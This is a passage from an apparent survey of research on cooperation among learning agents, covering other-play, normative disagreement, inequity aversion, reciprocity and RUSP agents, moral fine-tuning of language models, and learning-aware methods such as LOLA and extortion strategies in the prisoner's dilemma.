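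Researchers were still using this kind of test in 2025. In *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to a partner during play, each participant played with seven agents in each of three Overcooked kitchens. Developers have made real progress on handling partners' habits since 2019. But all these studies, from 2019 to 2025, used a two-player game with a common score. They can't show whether the agents would resist exploitation, because no one could gain by defecting. They also don't show how well people would work with agents built on 2026 models.

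### Removing arbitrary conventions

Another approach is to prevent agents from developing arbitrary habits. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. But agents from separate training runs may settle on different levers, so two of them match only one time in nine and get 0.11 on average. They would do much better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can pick out without agreeing in advance.

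The nine equal levers are symmetric, which means that swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint reward J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged.

During training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game. A rule like "always pull the third lever" then fails because the partner's third lever is a different lever.

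Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other limited hints about colour or number and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Self-play agents invent codes, such as using a hint about one colour to tell the partner to discard its first card. Shuffling the colours separately for each player makes such codes useless. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and compared how they scored with their training partners and with separately trained agents:

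| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they reveal nothing about how an agent will do with strangers.

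Twenty members of a board game club played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In comparisons of games played with the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 cases and worse in 3. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself, so doing well with them did not guarantee doing well with people.

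Other-play requires the developer to know the game's symmetries. This is easy with coloured cards, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding symmetries is computationally hard in general. They avoid the problem with a hierarchy of agents, each learning the best response to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar method without success. By training all the levels together, Cui and colleagues got competitive scores in Hanabi, including when their agents were paired with a bot that plays like a human.

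Other-play also works best if all the developers use it. Hu and colleagues present it as the training method that independent designers should agree on. Such an agreement is fairly easy when everyone receives the same reward, since no designer gains by breaking it. When their interests differ, a designer may gain by doing so.

### When cooperation has more than one meaning

Suppose two manufacturers can get a discount by ordering from the same supplier. Supplier B would save the first manufacturer 4 and the second 1. Supplier S would save each of them 2. If their purchasing agents choose different suppliers, neither saves anything:

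| | Second chooses B | Second chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

B and S are both cooperative outcomes, but the manufacturers rank them differently. This isn't a social dilemma, because no one gains by failing to coordinate. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, uses a game with the same payoffs.

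A developer who wants its agent to serve the group must decide which outcome is best. B has the higher total, 5 against 4. S is better for whoever gets less, 2 against 1. A third common standard is the product of the two payoffs, which is highest for a coin toss between B and S. The toss gives expected savings of 3 and 1.5, and so a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either supplier alone. All three standards are impartial, in that they would give the same answer if the two manufacturers swapped places. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call it normative disagreement when developers have trained their agents to follow different impartial standards.

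The researchers experimented with a learning version of tit-for-tat. Each agent has a cooperative policy, which maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and a punishment policy, which it uses when it detects defection. In the working draft, two agents trained separately to maximise the total payoff earned an average of 3.87 and 0.97 per round, and two trained separately to avoid inequality earned 2 each. When the researchers paired one of each kind, both earned 0, the worst possible result, even though each agent was trying to do what was best for the pair.

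Agents can disagree even if the developer never chooses a standard. The researchers also used a learning-aware method with no explicit measure of welfare. Agents trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, but different training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from separate runs earned only 1.30 and 0.70 when paired. In the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents cooperated without difficulty because every standard favours mutual cooperation. Experiments that use only such games will therefore not reveal the problem.

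Punishment can make outcomes worse. In a more complicated game, two players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and one player gains more from these coins than the other. An agent trained to avoid inequality sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a coin of its own to make their payoffs more equal. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff can mistake this for defection and punish it.

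Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept several standards. If an agent's partner is following another standard on the agent's list, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its standards. In the supplier game, two agents with at least one standard in common did well, and coordination failed only when they shared none.

But another agent can exploit this flexibility. If the first manufacturer's agent accepts either supplier and the second's accepts only S, the agents will always choose S. The first manufacturer gets 2, which is better than nothing but less than the 4 it would get from B. Each owner therefore has a reason to send an agent that won't compromise, and if both do, neither saves anything. The method also assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards, and a developer has to write the list of standards by hand.

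### Working out what a partner wants

An agent that doesn't know its partner's aims could try to infer them during play. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, developed a method called HOP that does this. The agent starts with a list of goals its partner might have and a probability for each. A neural network predicts how a partner with each goal would act. After every action, the agent updates its beliefs:

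new belief in a goal ∝ old belief × probability of the action if the partner had that goal

For example, in a hunting game, the partner may be after a stag, which takes two hunters to catch, or a hare, which takes one. At first the agent considers both equally likely. The partner then takes a step that it would take 80 per cent of the time if it wanted the stag and 20 per cent if it wanted the hare. The agent now puts the probability that the partner wants the stag at 0.8, and after a second such step, at 0.94. When a new episode begins, the agent starts from what it learned about the partner's goals in earlier episodes.

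To choose an action, the agent samples possible goals for its partners from its current beliefs and searches ahead to estimate each action's value. It repeats this several times and favours the actions with the highest average value. Huang and colleagues tested HOP in a stag hunt and in a game where each player prefers to leave a burdensome job to others. HOP adapted to unfamiliar agents within a few episodes, and did so better than several alternatives, including one trained to value others' rewards.

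HOP addresses two weaknesses of a shared objective, because the agent doesn't assume that its partners share its habits or will cooperate. But all the partners in these tests were artificial, and the method needs a suitable list of goals. HOP also finds only the response that is best for the agent itself. That response depends on what the partner does in both test games, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it is always to defect, however well the agent understands its partner.

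### Learning from a population's records

A developer may also have records of how members of a group have interacted with each other. Loftin and colleagues study mathematically when an outsider could learn to cooperate from such records. In their model, two players repeat a game for a fixed number of rounds, and each has private information about its own payoffs. The outsider sees records of many earlier pairs, including each player's payoffs, and then plays with a member of the group.

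Loftin and colleagues assume that the group's members are consistent and compatible. A member is consistent if, over the whole game, it earns nearly as much as it could have earned by always playing the best single action, given what its partner did. Members are compatible if any two of them do about as well as they would in some efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

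These assumptions alone don't guarantee that an outsider can cooperate with the group, because its members might signal their preferences through an arbitrary series of opening moves, which the outsider has to learn from the records. If members are consistent but not compatible, even unlimited records may not help, since the group may never have found a good outcome. If they are compatible but not consistent, they might punish the outsider for the rest of the game after a single mistake in the opening moves, so the outsider would have to imitate them perfectly.

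When both assumptions hold, the outsider can imitate a member just long enough to reach a good pattern of play. It then commits to a strategy based on that pattern, chosen so that the partner's best response leaves the partner about as well off as before. Because the partner is consistent, it will find a response nearly as good as the best one. The number of records needed depends mainly on how long the outsider must imitate. With two actions per round, the main factor in the researchers' bound is about 4,000 for five rounds of imitation, 4 million for ten, and a 61-digit number for a full game of 100 rounds.

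But the assumption of consistency rules out the cooperation that a social dilemma requires. Loftin and colleagues use the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as in the first section. If a partner cooperates in every round, a player who also cooperates earns 2 per round but could have earned 3 by defecting. A consistent player therefore can't keep cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so by the researchers' definition, an outsider succeeds if its partner gets about 1 per round. The theory is more useful for games like the choice of supplier, where both cooperative outcomes are equilibria.

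It may also be hard to get suitable records, because a manufacturer would have to reveal its past costs along with its orders. The proofs are valid whether or not human buyers are consistent, but applying them to human buyers requires showing that they are.

### What a test of transfer would need

A sensible first test is to pair agents from separate training runs. This is easy to do, and Hu and colleagues consider good results necessary for playing well with people. But good results aren't sufficient, since their self-play agent did well with separately trained versions of itself and badly with the board game players.

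A fuller test would place a few centrally trained agents in groups with people and with agents from developers who had no part in the training. The game would need both a temptation to defect and several acceptable ways of cooperating. Cleanup could work if the players differed in how much they gained from apples, so that they disagreed about who should clean. The researchers would pay each person according to that person's own score. They would also let some of the artificial partners keep learning, because a partner may need many games to learn that it can exploit a centrally trained agent.

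For comparison, the researchers would run otherwise identical groups with self-interested agents in place of the centrally trained ones. They would choose their welfare measures in advance and report each party's earnings as well as the total. They would also vary the number of centrally trained agents, down to one per group, since a large team of them could do well just by cooperating with each other.

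The gain in welfare would count as transfer only if it lasted after the partners had had time to adapt and didn't come entirely at the expense of the agent's owner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent would have to earn close to 2 per round with partners willing to cooperate and not much less than 1 with those who always defect. Finally, the researchers could show the owners what each kind of agent had earned and let them choose which to use in the next round. If most owners then switched to self-interested agents, the shared objective would have failed the test of adoption, even if it had raised total welfare while it was in use.

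## Giving agents social preferences and reciprocity

Agents trained on a shared objective cooperate because their developer arranged the whole group's rewards. Another approach is to give each agent its own social motives, which it keeps whoever its partners are. A purchasing agent might forecast honestly as long as other buyers do, and stop when they exploit it. An agent's motives have to respond to how others behave, because an agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit.

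### Envy and guilt

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, both when they have less than others and when they have more. Hughes and colleagues turned this idea, called inequity aversion, into a reward for learning agents. In a group of N, an agent with reward rᵢ learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

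where the sums are over the other agents. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, a simple model of envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, a simple model of guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an inequity-averse player's choice depends on what its partner does. Against a cooperator, the player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 3β by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if β is above one third. Against a defector, it gets −3α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects, whereas an agent that receives the average of the two payoffs would cooperate. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium between two inequity-averse players, so they may never cooperate.

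In Harvest and Cleanup, agents collect apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would make an agent look unfairly rich just for eating an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore had agents compare running totals in which older rewards fade. The penalties apply at every step, so they add up even when β is small. The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Guilt and envy worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned much more than self-interested ones, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help, probably because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. When the researchers delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefits disappeared. This suggests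 that the penalties work as an early warning, because they arrive as soon as an agent gets ahead, long before the damage to the apple supply shows up.

Both motives have drawbacks. Fines used up much of what the group gained in Harvest. Guilt resolved Cleanup only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable".

### A preferred division of rewards

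Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

An angle, θ, describes how reward is split between an agent and the others. Its tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. If an agent collects 10 apples while the others average 2, θ is 11°. If everyone collects the same number, it is 45°. Each agent has a target angle, θ*, and learns from its own reward minus a penalty, w × |θ* − θ|, for missing the target. A target of 0° means all the reward should go to the agent, and a target of 90° means it should all go to others. An agent with a 45° target is penalised both for exploiting others and for being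 exploited, so its incentives depend on how others behave, whereas an agent with a 90° target is not penalised for being exploited.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The table shows the average total reward and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same:

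| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned high totals but shared them very unequally, with most agents working for the group while a few specialised in collecting the apples. Agents in the varied populations learned more general policies. In one successful population for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often left the last apple in a patch. They also kept further away from other agents and went to clean while apples were still in view.

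McKee and colleagues attribute these results to diversity, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. They had no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the high average target could explain much of the success. At 45°, where they tested both uniform and mixed populations, variation made little difference. They also evaluated agents only with members of their own population, so the results don't show how the agents would do with agents from other populations.

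### Two policies and a rule for switching

A developer can also build reciprocity directly into an agent. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) first use self-play to train a cooperative policy with a shared objective and a selfish policy with separate rewards.

The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy. When its partner does something the cooperative policy would not have done, the agent estimates what the partner gained:

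debit = Q(partner's actual action) − Q(cooperative action)

Here Q is the partner's expected future reward if both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates it by simulating the rest of the game many times from each action. The agent keeps a running total of these debits, and once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy. It follows that policy just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then goes back to cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 in each round of mutual defection, so two rounds of punishment are enough.

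Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in a game called Coins. Two players collect coins of two colours on a small grid. Any coin is worth 1 point, but taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2. They compared the switching agent with three others, including a version of grim trigger that turned selfish for good as soon as its partner departed from the cooperative policy:

| Agent | Reward when paired with its own kind | Reward lost to a selfish partner, compared with being selfish too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
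|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Switching | 63 | 16 | 33 |

Only partners of the switching agent did better by cooperating. Grim trigger did as badly as pure selfishness because two separately trained cooperators rarely make exactly the same moves, and it treated every difference as a defection. The switching agent ignores an unfamiliar move unless the partner gains by it, so it is more tolerant of the differences in habits that caused trouble in Overcooked.

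When Lerer and Peysakhovich paired the agent with a new self-interested learner in Coins, the learner came to cooperate and both earned more. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. The researchers tried the same test in a version of the video game Pong, but the training was too unstable.

The switching agent has to see its partner's actions, know its partner's rewards and simulate the game as it plays. It also relies on any two cooperative policies working well together, which they don't when two manufacturers prefer different suppliers. With twelve buyers instead of two players, it isn't clear how to punish one defector, because an agent that started exaggerating its forecasts would also hurt the buyers who had been honest.

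### When a partner's actions are hidden

A purchasing agent usually can't see whether another buyer has exaggerated. For cases like this, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, developed a simpler agent that looks only at its own total reward. It has the same two policies and cooperates as long as its total is above

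threshold = (1 − m) × reward expected with a cooperator + m × reward expected with a defector

where m, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In practice, the first term is a low estimate, such as the bottom tenth percentile of simulated games, so that ordinary bad luck doesn't trigger punishment.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested their agents in Fishery, a game in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1, but if an agent leaves it alone, it swims across and grows into one worth 3 to the other agent. Their agents cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped selfish partners from fully exploiting them. Peysakhovich and Lerer also proved that, in a broad class of games, cooperating with such an agent earns a higher reward in the long run than defecting.

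But an agent that watches its own reward may need too many steps to tell defection from bad luck. In one version of Pong, a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. A second version replaced the penalty with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, which has the same average. In games of 1,000 steps, the agent could no longer detect defection quickly enough. Its partner had gained 3.3 points by cooperating instead of being selfish under the fixed penalty, but lost 5.7 by doing so under the random one. With the earlier agent, which evaluates the partner's actions, the partner still gained 2.5 points by cooperating.

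An agent that judges others by results can also punish them when they have done nothing wrong. If a fire at a supplier's plant delayed everyone's parts, a purchasing agent that watched only its own deliveries might start exaggerating even though no one had defected. Raising m makes this less likely but also lets more real defection go unpunished.

Mistakes can lower both players' rewards because the partner may retaliate. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one misreads a move as defection, it defects, its partner copies it a round later, and the two then take turns defecting. Each averages a reward of 1.5 per round instead of 2, and a second mistake can leave both defecting. The switching agents recover more easily. One that evaluates actions returns to cooperation after a limited punishment, and one that tracks its own reward returns sooner if the partner does it a favour.

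People also judge actions by their results. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person chose between two dice, one likely to split some money fairly and the other likely to split it unfairly. Others responded much more to how the die fell than to which die the person had chosen. An agent that judged only intentions might therefore mispredict how people react when its own actions turn out badly by chance.

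### Learning to reciprocate from uncertain relationships

Baker wanted agents to learn reciprocity without being given a rule for it. An agent will learn to watch its partner only if partners behave differently from one another and it can't tell in advance which kind it has met. Ordinary self-interested learners soon all defect, so their behaviour doesn't vary. Baker's method, randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), makes it vary by changing how much the agents value each other's rewards in every training episode.

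At the start of an episode, the program divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may contain only one agent. Within each group, it draws random weights for how much each agent values its own reward and each of the others', and scales them so that every agent's weights add up to 1. For two agents, the result might be:

| | Weight on A's reward | Weight on B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **A learns from** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
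| **B learns from** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the reward-sharing scheme described earlier, all the agents use the same fixed weights. Here the weights differ between agents and change every episode.

Each agent sees only its own noisy copy of the true weights, along with a measure of how noisy each number is. The program draws these noise levels separately for every agent and every weight, up to a maximum σ. One agent may therefore know that the two are allies while the other has almost no idea and has to infer it from what its partner does.

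Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where each received only its own reward and knew this for certain. The agents no longer had a stake in each other's rewards, so any cooperation had to come from what they had learned.

The main test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave each agent a reward of 2 for mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection. A lone defector got 4, and its partner lost 2. Training games lasted ten rounds on average and test games exactly ten. Ordinary self-interested agents learned to always defect. RUSP agents learned to cooperate with each other, and did so sooner when σ was higher. Baker also paired RUSP agents with one partner that always defected and another that always cooperated. The RUSP agents defected more often against the defector, so they weren't cooperating with everyone regardless of behavior.

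Baker next varied how equally teammates shared rewards. Agents that shared fully and knew their relationships exactly never learned to reciprocate, probably because they could tell from their input whether a partner was a teammate and did not need to observe its behaviour. Less equal sharing and more uncertainty about relationships both made reciprocity appear sooner. However, the standard for reciprocity in this comparison was low, because an agent passed if it defected just once more in ten rounds against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator.

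Pairs of agents that received the same noisy information all ended up defecting. When their information was equally noisy but separate, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that defected every time. Occasional training against older versions of themselves made the agents' reciprocity much more stable.

### Reputation and alliances

An agent among twelve buyers may also need to judge others by how they have treated third parties. Baker tested this with three agents, two of which played each round while the third watched. In one test, a RUSP agent watched an agent that always defected or always cooperated, then played with it in the last round. The RUSP agent usually treated this partner as the partner had treated others. Neither self-interested agents nor RUSP agents trained without uncertainty learned to do this.

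A harder test produced weaker results. An agent first played a few rounds with another RUSP agent, then watched that agent play against one that always defected, and finally played both. It should have cooperated with the RUSP agent and defected against the constant defector. In the best training runs it did so, though "by no means perfectly" in Baker's words, cooperating up to 60 per cent more with the RUSP agent. This required uncertainty in training and many games against older versions of the agents. Baker later found that reputation developed more reliably when some agents in training also wanted others to do badly, but reported this only as an informal observation.

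RUSP agents also learned to form alliances. In Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for only two of its three agents, two often teamed up against the third. Average reward rose and total deaths fell, but in some runs one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths.

In Harvest and Cleanup, RUSP agents earned total rewards comparable to those of earlier methods, but uncertainty made no difference, so the evidence that it matters comes mainly from the simpler games and Oasis. Baker reports only the groups' total reward in Harvest and Cleanup, which doesn't show whether the agents would have resisted a free-rider. All the experiments used small groups of artificial agents, and training in Oasis took millions of episodes.

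### Moral training for language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried similar ideas on language models, which begin with some knowledge of cooperation from the text they learned from. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, by having it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat or another learning model. Fine-tuning means giving an already trained model further training. The researchers compared several rewards:

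- The selfish reward was the model's own payoff.
- The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The deontological reward was a penalty for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round.
- A combined reward added this penalty to the model's own payoff.

These moral rewards differ in how well they protect the agent from exploitation. With this game's payoffs, the utilitarian reward is higher for cooperating than for defecting, even against a defector, so it leaves the agent open to exploitation, as a shared objective does. The deontological rule forbids exploiting a cooperator but allows retaliation, and the combined reward gives the model a reason to retaliate.

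Tennant and colleagues found that the models learned moral strategies, even though the prompt asked for the choice that would earn the highest score. Some of these strategies carried over to other simple games. They also trained some models to be selfish for the first half of the episodes and moral for the second half, and found that moral training could replace the selfish strategy, which is encouraging for developers who want to correct a selfish model. They didn't test the reverse order, so it is unclear whether moral strategies would survive later selfish training.

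*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a model reason in a chosen moral framework, then tested it on dilemmas unlike those in training. The score for deontological choices rose from about 0.21 to 0.66. Utilitarian training also worked, but virtue ethics was harder to teach. The dilemmas were written scenarios, so the results don't show what the model would do when a partner could take advantage of it.

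How far the effects of training spread may depend on the game. *Pedagogical Games*, from 2026, reports that training a model only on numerical games cut its harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings by up to 35 per cent. The reduction occurred after training on repeated public goods games, where each contribution benefits the whole group, but not after training on two-player reciprocity games. The games also had to be suitably difficult for the model. Learning to reciprocate with one partner may therefore not make a model more considerate in general.

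There is less evidence about how moral training holds up under selfish pressure. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints made language models more cooperative but could also make them easier for self-interested agents to exploit. Training can also make agents selfish. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used a single fine-tuning method to turn OpenAI's GPT-4o into either a selfish "rational" agent or a moral one. In several prisoner's dilemmas, the two agents made opposite choices at the same point in the game.

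### Who chooses the motives, and who keeps them

A developer who gives an agent social motives has to decide which ones, and the best choice depends on the game. Guilt worked in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, but someone developing a purchasing agent may not know which kind of dilemma the agent will face. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation as maximising the sum of the payoffs, and note that a developer could use another standard, such as one that penalises inequality. With RUSP, the developer has less to specify but still has to choose the range of relationships that agents meet in training.

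The owner can also remove the motives. In Cleanup, an owner whose agent plays with guilty ones does better by sending a selfish agent and leaving the cleaning to the others. Reciprocity gives owners a better reason to keep it. Suppose agents meet at random for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and each owner chooses either tit-for-tat or constant defection. The total payoffs to the owner's agent are:

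| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 12 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat earns more on average if more than one in nine agents use it and the agents seldom misread each other, so even a self-interested owner may choose it.

But once everyone reciprocates, an agent that always cooperates earns just as much as one that reciprocates. Geng and colleagues similarly show that, between the learners they study, a patient partner's best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate unconditionally, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium. An owner who expects only cooperative partners gains nothing from an agent's ability to retaliate, and may remove it to save the computation needed to simulate the game or to avoid punishing someone by mistake. If enough owners do this, agents can again earn more by defecting than by cooperating.

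## Agents that influence how others learn

A learning-aware agent, which foresees how its behaviour changes what its partners learn, might cooperate without any social motive. If one buyer's honest forecasts this month led the other buyers' agents to forecast more honestly next month, honesty could lower that buyer's costs. The agents in the previous section reciprocate because their developer gave them a rule or adjusted their rewards. A learning-aware agent has to discover reciprocity for itself, but because it pursues only its own reward, a self-interested owner has less reason to replace it.

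An agent that can lead its partner to cooperate may also be able to lead that partner to accept a small share of the gains.

### Looking one step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* introduced one of the first methods of this kind, called LOLA after the paper's title. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define two agents' policies. V¹(θ¹, θ²) is the total discounted reward that agent 1 can expect, and V² is agent 2's. An ordinary learner changes θ¹ in the direction that increases V¹(θ¹, θ²) fastest, as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the value it will have after agent 2's next learning step:

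V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ², and η is the size of agent 2's step. If the step is small, this value is approximately

V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The second term measures how much agent 2's step will help or hurt agent 1. Agent 2's step depends on θ¹, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 behaves. LOLA differentiates through this dependence, while treating ∇₂V¹ as fixed, and arrives at the update

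change in θ¹ = δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²

where δ is agent 1's own step size. The first term is the ordinary update. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V² describes how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇₂V¹ describes how much agent 1 would benefit.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows why this favours reciprocity. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a + r × y, where a is unconditional cooperation, r is reciprocity, as in the first section, and y is how often its partner cooperates. With that section's payoffs, the partner gains 2r − 1 for each extra act of cooperation. An ordinary learner in agent 1's place lowers both a and r, because raising either makes it cooperate more, which reduces its own payoff. LOLA's second term is zero for a, because a doesn't affect the partner's incentive. For r, the term is 2η(2 − r), which is always positive. A LOLA agent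 therefore lowers a, but it also raises r whenever 2η(2 − r) is greater than y, the payoff it loses per unit increase in r. If r is 0 and the partner cooperates half the time, the partner's learning rate η has to be above one eighth for the agent to raise r.

In the full repeated game, LOLA agents with exact gradients played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent at the end of training, against 21 per cent for ordinary learners. Average rewards per round depended on who was paired with whom. Mutual cooperation pays −1 each in this version, and mutual defection pays −2:

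| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and an agent that expects its partner to use LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An owner choosing between ordinary learning and LOLA does better with LOLA, whichever of the two the partner uses. An agent that looks one step further ahead than LOLA gains no advantage over a LOLA agent. Owners therefore have a stronger reason to adopt LOLA than to adopt a shared objective, although these results cover only a few learning methods in one game.

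LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in Coins. When they had access to each other's policy parameters, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were of their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. An agent that takes coins indiscriminately would score 50 per cent.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other's learning without having to adapt to being shaped itself. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA tries to remove this inconsistency, while another successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, combines LOLA with a method that has stronger convergence guarantees. These methods help little with the seven human buyers, who learn but have no parameters that an agent could read or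 differentiate.

### Influencing a partner over many games

Later methods plan much further ahead by treating the partner's learning as part of the environment. One long episode covers many games, and the partner updates its policy between them. The agent maximizes its total reward over all the games, so it can accept lower reward in early games if this changes the partner's policy to its advantage. The agent needs to observe the partner but doesn't need access to its parameters.

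*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) describes two methods for training agents to influence how others learn, M-FOS and Shaper, and develops a third, COALA-PG. Ordinary learners usually update after a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one game slightly changes how the partner plays in all later games. COALA-PG credits the action with the later rewards from the whole batch. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network with the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to the current game, the agents defected.

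Advantage Alignment is a cheaper method. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use it because LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. An advantage, A, is how much better a choice turned out than the average from the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training reinforces an agent's action in proportion to its own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

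A¹ₜ + βγ × A²ₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ

where A¹ₜ and A²ₜ are the two agents' advantages in round t, the sum is over earlier rounds k, and β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose cooperating gives the agent an advantage of −1 and its partner an advantage of 2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the only earlier round gave the agent an advantage of 1, cooperating gets a credit of −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.62 and becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage was −1, the credit is −2.62 and cooperating becomes less likely. The agent learns to help a partner after doing well and to stop helping after doing badly. It needs the partner's rewards only during training.

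### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Researchers had seen learning-aware agents cooperate with each other but did not fully understand why. Meulemans and colleagues explain this cooperation through extortion, a strategy in which an agent makes cooperation its partner's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012.

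One example is a program that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested on people in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. The program defected in the first round. After that, it cooperated 69 per cent of the time following mutual cooperation, 54 per cent of the time when only it had defected, and never when its partner had defected. A partner that always defects gets 1 per round against this program, while one that always cooperates gets about 1.9. Cooperation is therefore the partner's best response, but the program then gets about 3.7, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

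Meulemans and colleagues first paired a learning-aware agent with ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent learned to extort them, even when it started by always defecting. Extortion earned more reward than mutual defection because it led the ordinary learners to cooperate.

They next paired two agents that had learned to extort. If both used the program described above, they would defect forever and earn 1 each. But each would also give the other an incentive to cooperate more. As the agents kept learning, both responded to this incentive and moved from extortion to cooperation.

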